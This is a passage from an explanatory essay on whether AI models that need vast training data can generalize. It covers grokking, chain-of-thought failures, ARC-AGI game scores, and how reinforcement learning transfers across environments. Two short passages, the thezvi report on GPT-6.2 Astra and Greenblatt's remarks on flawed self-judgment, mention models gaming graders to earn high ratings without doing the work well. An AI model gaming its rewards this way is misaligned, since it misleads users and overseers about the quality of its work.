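The network changes gradually, although its accuracy on new sums rises suddenly. Nanda and colleagues describe three phases, in which the network memorizes the answers, then builds the general method, then removes what it memorized. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the general method forms before the network does well on new sums, but the memorized answers interfere with it, and accuracy rises only as that interference disappears. A test on new sums halfway through training would therefore suggest that the network had only memorized answers,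 even though it had already built much of the general method.

The data stayed the same, so the network needed more training but not more examples. This is a clear case of slow learning that ends in a general rule, which is consistent with the cost view. But the new sums used the same 113 numbers as the training sums, so the test was in distribution. The result also depends on the training setup. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

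### Methods in the training data

Researchers cannot yet fully take apart a large language model, but they can estimate which training documents contributed to an answer. In principle, they could retrain the model without a given document and see how the answer changed, but doing this for every document would cost far too much. Influence tracing approximates the result by checking whether training on a document moves the model's weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. If it does, the document has a positive influence on that answer.

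*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used this approach and traced models' answers on reasoning questions to training documents that showed methods rather than the answers themselves. This counts against the idea that models reason by looking up stored answers, but it doesn't establish how general the methods are. A model that has read many explanations of how to calculate the slope of a line might be able to find the slope of any line but have no method for a new kind of problem. The deficit view could then be right about methods even if it is wrong about answers, because the model would need separate examples of each method.

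### Combining facts and steps

A network can learn one kind of rule that transfers to new facts and another that doesn't. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers to answer questions from facts stored in their weights, without writing out any steps. Some questions required comparing two things, such as the ages of two people. Others required composition, or using one fact to find another, as in "Where was Ann's mother born?" The networks learned both kinds, but only through grokking, which means that training had to continue long after they fit the training data. When tested on facts they had learned individually but never used in such questions, they could answer the comparison questions but not the composition questions.

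The reason is where the network stores its facts. A transformer processes its input through a series of layers, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) notes that standard transformers typically retrieve individual facts in the early layers. To compare two ages, the network can look up both at the same time in the early layers. The later layers then only need to compare the numbers, so the method works for any age the network has stored.

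In a composition question, the early layers find that Ann's mother is Beth, and the later layers must then look up Beth's birthplace. If the network has learned that birthplace only as a separate fact, the fact is stored in the early layers, which have already run. The network stores a second copy in the later layers only if training requires the fact as a second step. Wang and colleagues suggest sharing knowledge across layers, for instance by using the same weights in each, so that one copy of a fact would work for both steps.

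Here a single weakness causes both the need for more data and the poor generalization, as the deficit view predicts. The network needs extra examples to learn the same fact in a second place, and it fails on facts that had no such examples. But the weakness comes from a design that researchers can change, so it doesn't support the ceiling claim for neural networks in general. Changing the design may not fully solve the problem, though. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* reports that a network with shared weights may still not generalize to new facts as expected after grokking. Writing out the steps also helps, because once the model has written "Beth", it can start the second lookup from the first layer.

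Writing out intermediate steps does not guarantee that a model can combine operations it has learned, either. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. One operation shifted every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models were trained on three of the four possible sequences of two operations. They were 100% accurate on familiar combinations but 0.01% accurate on the fourth, which used the second operation twice.

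In that test, the models wrote the right steps but gave the wrong final answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on the two operations in one order and tested them on the other, the models wrote the wrong steps but still gave the right answers, because the order doesn't affect the result. A correct chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a model followed it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also prove a bound on the error on new data, but like the Ben-David bound, it is only an upper limit.

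Three combinations of two operations also do little to teach a model that operations can combine freely, much as a few Procgen levels taught agents little about new ones. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data in which only about 15 examples in 100,000 were of the previously unseen kind, the models quickly learned to handle it, so they probably already had most of what they needed.

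However, if a model needed examples of every combination, even a few of each would make training expensive. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two and a million sequences of three. More data would produce general skill here only if training on some combinations eventually taught the model to handle the rest. An experiment with two operations can't show whether that happens.

### The dispute over long puzzles

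A general procedure should also work on larger versions of the same problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports tests of models on puzzles that researchers can enlarge, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Standard models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which the paper attributes to a fundamental limitation.

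*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes this. (Its human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) It argues that the scoring treated limits on output length as an inability to reason, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that solution length is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the first and last objections. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, and one short rule generates all of them. Suppose a model follows this rule and gets each move right 99.9% of the time. It will finish the 10-disk puzzle without a mistake 36% of the time and the 15-disk puzzle practically never. Accuracy can therefore fall to nearly zero even if the model uses the right procedure and rarely makes mistakes. A person writing out 32,767 moves by hand would probably fail too.

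The comment recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that prints the moves. This would separate knowing the method from carrying it out, making it a fairer test of whether the model has learned a general procedure. But models do have to carry out long tasks in practice, and a small error rate at each step matters whenever they can't hand the work to a program or check it as they go.

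### What predicts the mixture

Language models use both stored patterns and general procedures, in proportions that vary by task. Memorization alone is less likely to explain success on a task with many possible inputs. A model could memorize the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 still added 83.4% of four-digit pairs correctly in base 10, so it must have relied on something more general than stored sums. It added only 14.6% correctly in base 9, so its method did not transfer well to an unfamiliar base.

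The best-supported predictor of where a procedure will fail is familiarity, meaning how often the training data included that version of the task and, for the ciphers, how probable the right answer is as text. The structure of the task also matters. A model that must answer without writing out intermediate steps should do better when it can look up several facts at once and compare them than when it must use one fact to find the next.

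These guides can also help researchers find failures in current models, which may do well on the older tests. Researchers could test a model on a rare version of a familiar task, where the right answer looks wrong and each of many steps depends on the last, and on a common version of the same length. If a model does equally well on both, it has probably learned a general procedure for that task, however much data it needed.

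## Can a model that needed vast training data learn new tasks from little?

A procedure for adding numbers doesn't help with tasks unrelated to arithmetic. To handle those, a model would need a way to learn from a handful of examples or a few minutes of experience. Slow training might produce this ability, just as it eventually produced a general method in the network that learned modular addition. The model would then need a lot of data to train but little to learn a new task, so the amount of training data would be a poor guide to how well it handles anything new. This is the main argument for the cost view.

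GPT-3's developers generally could not tell whether the model was learning a task from its input or recognizing it from pretraining. To tell the difference, researchers need to know every task a model has trained on.

### Recognizing a task or learning it

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients. To make an example, they multiplied each of eight random inputs by its coefficient, summed the results and added noise. A small transformer saw up to 16 examples of one task and had to predict the output for the next input. It trained on 128 million such sequences of examples. The researchers varied how many different tasks the sequences came from, then tested the transformer on tasks with new coefficients.

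They compared its predictions with two formulas. The first assumes that the training tasks are the only ones that exist, and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

estimated coefficients = Σ pᵢ × wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to e^(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the list of coefficients for training task i, Eᵢ is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The second formula is ridge regression, which allows any coefficients but slightly favors small ones. With a single coefficient, it is:

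estimated coefficient = Σxy ÷ (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the only training tasks were y = x and y = −x, and the new task is y = 3x, with two examples in the input, (1, 3) and (2, 6). The squared errors add up to 20 for y = x and 80 for y = −x, so the first formula selects y = x with near certainty and predicts 10 for x = 10. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 15 ÷ 5.25, or about 2.86, and predicts 28.6. More examples would bring the ridge prediction closer to the correct answer, 30, but would not improve the first formula's prediction.

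With few training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first formula and failed on new tasks. Above a threshold somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 training tasks, its predictions approached those of ridge regression, which are the best possible for new tasks of this kind.

The transformer trained on the same total number of sequences above and below the threshold, which came to 128,000 per task with 1,000 tasks and 128 per task with a million. Its ability to learn new tasks therefore depended on the variety of its training data, not the amount, as with the Procgen agents. The first formula is the best predictor for the training tasks, however many there are. The transformer generalized because it fit those tasks less closely than it could have, which is another case of an inductive bias that happened to suit the problem.

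The new tasks were not very different from the old ones, though, since they were still weighted sums with coefficients drawn from the same bell curve. The transformer had learned how to learn linear rules, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that it could learn nonlinear ones.

It is less obvious why language models should acquire the ability to learn from their input, because nobody designed ordinary text to teach it. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigates the cause. The transformers in the study had to label a handwritten character after seeing several labeled ones. A network could do this by storing every character's label in its weights or by finding the matching character in its input and copying the label. The researchers tested for the second ability using new characters with newly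 assigned labels.

The networks learned from context when the training data had many rare characters and when characters came in bursts, appearing several times in one input and then not for a long time. Text has both properties. A person's name may appear many times in one article and not once in the next million. In these experiments, networks that learned from their input often stored less in their weights, but they did both when a few characters were common and most were rare, roughly as words are. The many rare items that make training expensive may therefore also lead a network to learn from context, since a stored label is of little use if the character hardly ever returns.

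DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied the idea to an agent that acts in a simulated 3D world, called the Adaptive Agent (AdA). DeepMind trained AdA by reinforcement learning on an enormous variety of generated tasks, then fixed its weights and gave it several attempts at a task it had not seen, such as finding out which objects combine into the one it needs. AdA used what it discovered in earlier attempts to do better in later ones, and improved about as quickly as people did. But the new tasks came from the same simulated world, so this too was quick learning within a family of tasks.

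### Puzzles meant to resist memorization

In 2019, Chollet published a definition of intelligence and a test of quick learning, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle typically shows three colored grids before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children acquire by about age four, such as what an object is.

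*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains why systems that need vast training data were expected to fail on these puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers are useless, and it comes with too few examples for a system that has to gather statistics. The prediction held for years. In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models improved on most other tests as they grew, but not much on these puzzles.

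Two changes at test time raised scores. Teams in the 2024 competition briefly retrained a network on the examples in each puzzle, and the best result with this method was 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models wrote out long chains of reasoning before they answered. The Foundation regards these as the first language models with some ability to handle new problems, and says that models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. This supports part of the deficit view, because enlarging the training set was not enough to produce the skill. But the models that acquired it needed as much training data as their predecessors.

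CompressARC learns from much less data than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but it did worse on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It has only 76,000 weights and no pretraining, and it trains from scratch on the one puzzle it has to solve. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 version whose puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2, and 54% with added software that let it revise its answers. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two systems differ enormously in size, but needing little data was clearly not enough for CompressARC to do well on ARC-AGI-2.

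### Counting the actions a player needs

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. Later levels require combining what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and similarities to existing games. They considered two of the new games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. They published 25 games and kept 110 private. The rules of the private games overlap little with those of the public ones.

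The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take on their first attempt. For each level:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system takes, and h is the number taken by the median player among those who finished the level. Each action gives the system experience, so the score measures sample efficiency at test time. Thinking does not lower the score. If the median player took 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%. One that takes 100 would score 1%, but the Foundation stops a run after five times the human number of actions. Taking fewer actions than the median player raises the score slightly, up to a cap.

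Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels and finishes no others scores 6/15, or 40%. A system that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people do on each level scores 25%. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.50%. It could have got this score by finishing only the first level, which is meant as a tutorial, in about one game out of 13.

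The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that each game can be solved by some people without training. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. This doesn't show that a typical person solves every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

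### From less than 1% to 99.9%

The early failures were the kind the deficit view predicts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 replays of two models that both scored below 0.5%. The models often noticed what a key did but not how it mattered for the game as a whole. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions because its mistaken idea of what a click did happened to work there. It kept that idea on the second level and never recovered.

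Part of the trouble came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls which information it receives and keeps. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarize older material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

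In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on 55 of the private games. The table compares its results with those of earlier models. The roughly 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's estimate, quoted in a forum comment by intenex. The entry for Nvidia's harness comes from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which does not give a score.

| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
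|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% with OpenAI's memory handling |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% with OpenAI's memory handling |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes up the improvement in the model with the effect of the harness. Astra did much better than Sol under both setups. It scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, and 99.9% to about 30% with OpenAI's memory handling.

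The often-repeated claim that Astra beat people on 96% of levels comes from its results with the second harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the median player on 96.0% of levels with that harness, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so it is a higher standard than the typical tester's performance.

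The standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other, because it gives every model the same conditions. The other is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person remembers between moves what they were trying to do. This second harness preserves the model's own thoughts and gives no hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that rival developers cannot use it, while TNW says that it relies on documented features that any developer can call.

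Some harnesses do contain such help. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the score stayed at 0%. This kind of help transfers poorly, and a high score with it is mostly evidence of the researchers' skill.

ARC Prize's replays suggest how Astra learned so quickly. Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In a separate test, it could write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, then others to handle fights and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. People had no such tools, so that test doesn't fairly compare Astra with them. Still, its behavior looks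 much more like building a model of the game than matching the game to a stored one.

The run that scored 99.9% took few actions but a lot of computation. It cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A model can therefore be more sample-efficient than people on a new task and still be much more expensive.

These results are strong evidence against one testable form of the ceiling claim. ARC Prize specified the kind of unfamiliar task in advance and kept most of the games private. It also expected that a system that could solve them might still need far more actions than people. Within six months of the test's release, a model trained on vast data needed about half as many actions as people.

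### How the deficit view can answer

The games may have been less new to Astra than they seem. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI systems reason well only where their training covers enough of the subject and where a program can check the answers. They suspected that even the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 had become familiar to these systems. In one test, a Gemini model correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC or its colors. The model had evidently seen many ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this exposure had helped, or whether it was intentional.

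A developer could prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 in a similar way, by using a program to generate many lookalike games and training the model on them until it was good at games of this type. The Foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. But developers rarely reveal all their training data, so outsiders can't rule out such training.

If Astra did train on lookalikes, it still could not have memorized the private games, whose rules it had to discover as it played. It would resemble Raventós and colleagues' transformer above the threshold, which had learned to learn any task within one family. A proponent of the deficit view could then accept the score and dispute how wide the family is. A good test would use a kind of task that no developer had a reason to prepare for. Commercial games provide a little evidence of this sort. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6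 Sol won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. This contradicts the prediction of almost certain failure on unseen games, but it is one success in the sequel to a well-known game.

Dependence on prior knowledge doesn't by itself distinguish models from people, so Chollet and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way. People also did badly in Dubey and colleagues' game once they could no longer use what they knew about objects. In ARC-AGI games, people can still use basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. They might lose much of their advantage in games where that knowledge didn't help.

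A better answer is that, as ARC Prize points out, the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and there is a definite goal, though the player has to find it. Nothing changes while the player thinks. A wrong guess usually wastes only a few actions, and finishing a level confirms that something worked. A new manager in a failing company has none of these advantages. For reasons like these, ARC Prize does not consider Astra's score proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

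Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the robustness of Astra's new ability "THE key question". He accepts that the model builds symbolic models of the games, a technique he had recommended for years, but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He published this on launch day and labeled it very tentative. In 2018, he treated data hunger and poor extrapolation as signs of one underlying problem. If a data-hungry system can now build the kind of model he wanted, data hunger does not always come with poor extrapolation.

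Some evidence supports his expectation. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. This is one commentator's summary of user reactions, and he attributes some of the trouble to the model pursuing whatever an automatic grader would reward. That part of the trouble would come from the training objective and wouldn't show that the model can't learn from little data. Still, the report suggests that quick learning in games with a fixed goal may not carry over to work where the goal is unclear.

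### What learning from context leaves out

In-context learning does not last. Playing a game does not change Astra's weights, so if it plays the same game in a new session without its old notes, it has to discover the rules again. A person who learns a game still knows most of it the next day, and may be better at similar games for years.

The size of a model's input also limits how much it can learn this way. One frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, at about one character each, so the standard harness's limit of 175,000 characters holds about 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to finish one level in the public games, so a model could lose access to the first frames of a level before it reached the end. Summaries fit more of the game within the limit, but the model has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. The difference between Astra's two scores partly reflects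 how much information can be lost.

Developers can save a model's notes and load them in the next session. This works well for facts and short rules, such as which control rotates which object. It works less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and hundreds of pages of notes leave less room in the model's context window for the task itself. A job that takes a person months to learn may need more experience than notes can convey.

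To make a new skill permanent, developers normally have to change the model's weights, which again takes a lot of data. The teams that retrained a network on each ARC puzzle needed only a few examples, but they trained on one puzzle at a time and usually created more examples by rotating the grids or swapping colors. It is much harder to do this for everything a model encounters in use without damaging what it has already learned.

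## Does training on more tasks produce general skill or a collection of separate skills?

Developers now add many lasting skills to language models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practices tasks whose answers a program can check. If this practice also improves the model on tasks it never practiced, enough of it could produce general skill, as the cost view predicts. If it mostly helps with similar tasks, developers have to add skills one at a time, and the model will fail at tasks that require skills they haven't added.

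### How a model learns from its own attempts

RLVR repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at one task, such as eight solutions to an algebra problem. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program, the verifier, gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below.
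4. The algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Learning from a verifier takes a lot of experience because the verifier provides at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long, and doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Hard tasks provide even less information. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail more than 99% of the time. Every reward then equals the group's average, and the model learns nothing from that group.

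The model therefore needs a reasonable chance of success before reinforcement learning starts. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, this is why developers also need examples from human experts in every field. The essay describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data, in which developers use computation to find good attempts and the model then learns to predict them, much as it learned to predict web text.

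### The case that developers add skills one at a time

As evidence, the essay cites how specific the expert data are. Data companies advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write sample market research. The industry earns billions of dollars a year. The essay also cites the gap between open models and the best closed ones, which is only about four months. It infers that data drive most progress, because a rival can copy data by querying a model but can't copy hidden training methods that way. However, rivals can also learn methods from published papers and new employees.

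Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a similar argument based on training environments. An environment is the software in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a mock website, together with tasks and a verifier. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds environments, which describes one engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single failure seen in a frontier model. He concedes that reinforcement learning may generalize better than this suggests, but thinks that if it did, AI companies would have done more to demonstrate it by now.

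Spending on training environments is weak evidence either way. If environments improved a model well beyond their own tasks, each would be worth more, and developers would still buy many. They would also still target tasks where they had seen the model fail. Knowing whether each new skill takes less practice than the last would be more informative.

### Changed rules and other subjects

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. One task was to write an equation that makes 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test. The other task was to follow a route through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in a test. The prompt always stated the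 current rule. In further tests, the rules stayed the same but the images changed.

| Change between training and test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| "Left" and "right", streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
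| "Left" and "right", streets shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities worldwide instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The score of 1.3% is so low that the model was probably still giving compass directions. Reinforcement learning helped in every test, but only a little with the new card values, where the model still failed about 85% of the time. Without some supervised fine-tuning first, every attempt to train the model on the card game with reinforcement learning failed because the model gave long, unstructured answers. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under the new rule after too much supervised fine-tuning.

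Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning may depend partly on the fine-tuning data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by filtering that data, and cites work in which fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers sometimes matched or beat reinforcement learning.

A new subject is a bigger change than a new rule. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much in other areas. They then trained two copies of a model with 14 billion weights only on mathematics problems, one to reproduce a stronger model's step-by-step solutions and the other by reinforcement learning.

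| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning in mathematics raised programming scores by 11 points, which is hard to explain if the training taught only mathematics. But the model is unlikely to have learned planning from mathematics problems. Its score rose from 10.7% to over 65% with both methods, which suggests that it could already plan to some extent and that training taught it to work through a question and give a usable answer.

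### New ability or better use of old ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this explanation by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is:

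1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before RLVR, solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and B never. Its average score on one attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 128 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this, because the researchers found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of attempts.

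If this holds generally, RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, and pretraining determines how much it can do at all. Greater reliability still matters, because a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

Later work disputes this limit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a small model's mathematics scores by 15.7% on average. But these scores measure success on a single attempt. Yue and colleagues also found gains on that measure, so the improvement doesn't show that the model acquired new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on tasks in a planned order can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

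Training on more varied problems may also help. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments. The model trained on the artificial problems scored higher in programming when given ten attempts, and also did better in mathematics, which was not part of the training. Because the comparison was between two trained models, it doesn't show that either could solve problems the base model couldn't.

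### From one environment to another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. Models with 3 billion weights gained an average of 51 points in the environment where they were trained and 3.3 points in the others. Models with 7 billion weights gained 41 and 3.4 points.

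Training transferred better between related environments. The larger model's shopping score rose from 28.6% to 47.1% after training with the search engine, because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. But training in the grid world reduced its shopping score to 10.3%. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and the model had learned to rely on that list as a shortcut. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning in one domain often lowers performance in others.

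Practice transferred well within an environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Models trained in all five environments in turn could do about as well in each as a model trained on a mixture. The models seem to have learned separate skills that don't interfere much with each other, which favors the deficit view. But training in a single environment does little to make a model learn what environments have in common.

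### How transfer grows with variety

A better test is to add environments and measure performance in new ones. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did this with models of 4 to 14 billion weights. They separately increased the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task, and defined the loss as −log(success rate). For each quantity D, they fitted the curve:

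loss = K/D^α + L∞

As in the Chinchilla formula, K/D^α is the part of the loss that increasing D can remove, and L∞ is the rest. A larger α means faster improvement as D increases. They also distinguished new worlds, such as another code repository, app or website, from new tools or rules within a world. The last column below follows from the formula.

| What increases | α | Increase that halves the removable loss |
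|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | About 5 times |
| Tools and rules within a world | 0.28 | About 12 times |
| Tasks | About 0.26 | About 14 times |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | About 550 times |

Adding tasks did almost nothing when there were few environments. The clearest result comes from software repair, where variety improved transfer without any increase in the amount of training. When He and colleagues spread the same number of environments over eight repositories instead of one, with computation held fixed, success in unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%.

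Other work also finds that performance rises with more training environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that performance grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of environments, but soon levels off if the environments are too similar. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that training in artificial environments raised scores on three tests of tool use by about 4 to 12 points. *EnvFactory* (2026) infers diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the comparison doesn't show that each new environment helped less.

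The models in some of these experiments must have learned more than facts about their training environments. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes search agents that trained in a fictional world and did about as well in new ones that shared no facts with it, including one ten times larger. The agents had learned a way of searching that worked in other worlds of this type.

The rising curves favor the cost view, but mostly for new examples of familiar kinds of environment. Success in a ninth repository after training on eight is much weaker evidence of general skill than success in running a shop after training on repositories. Researchers would need to increase the number of different kinds of environment, and test each model on a kind absent from its training, to find out whether practice eventually produces general skill. Xi and colleagues' results suggest that scores on such a test might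 not rise smoothly, because adding the grid world after the crafting game lowered the larger model's shopping score from 38.3% to 23.0%. But two environments are far too few to show what hundreds would do.

### Learning on the job

Even if practice transfers poorly, a model could learn each skill when it needed it. In an earlier essay, however, Patel argued that current models cannot improve at a job the way employees do. He compared instructing them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

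Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in a reply quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as a reinforcement learning algorithm updates a model. A model could also learn this way, using a colleague's feedback and its own judgment of the results. He thinks current systems are worse at this than people partly because they learn less from each update, in part because people can work out what caused a success or failure. Current systems also judge their own work less reliably, and training on flawed judgments can teach a model to get high ratings without doing the work well. Greenblatt considers both differences a matter of degree and thinks AI systems are improving on both.

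The later Dwarkesh Podcast essay expresses doubt that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. Greenblatt's reply gives no measurements showing otherwise. The article that quotes him notes that employees also need a lot of training and many aren't profitable for years. But a new employee can usually correct a mistake after a manager explains it once. If a model needs hundreds of attempts to learn the same thing, it can't learn from a client who complains once a week, even if it learns in principle as an employee does.

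## Could broad training coverage make generalization to new situations unnecessary?

A model that needs separate practice for every skill could still do a job well if its training covered nearly everything the job involves. According to this coverage argument, the deficit view is correct, but the weakness rarely matters because a system with broad enough training rarely encounters anything unfamiliar.

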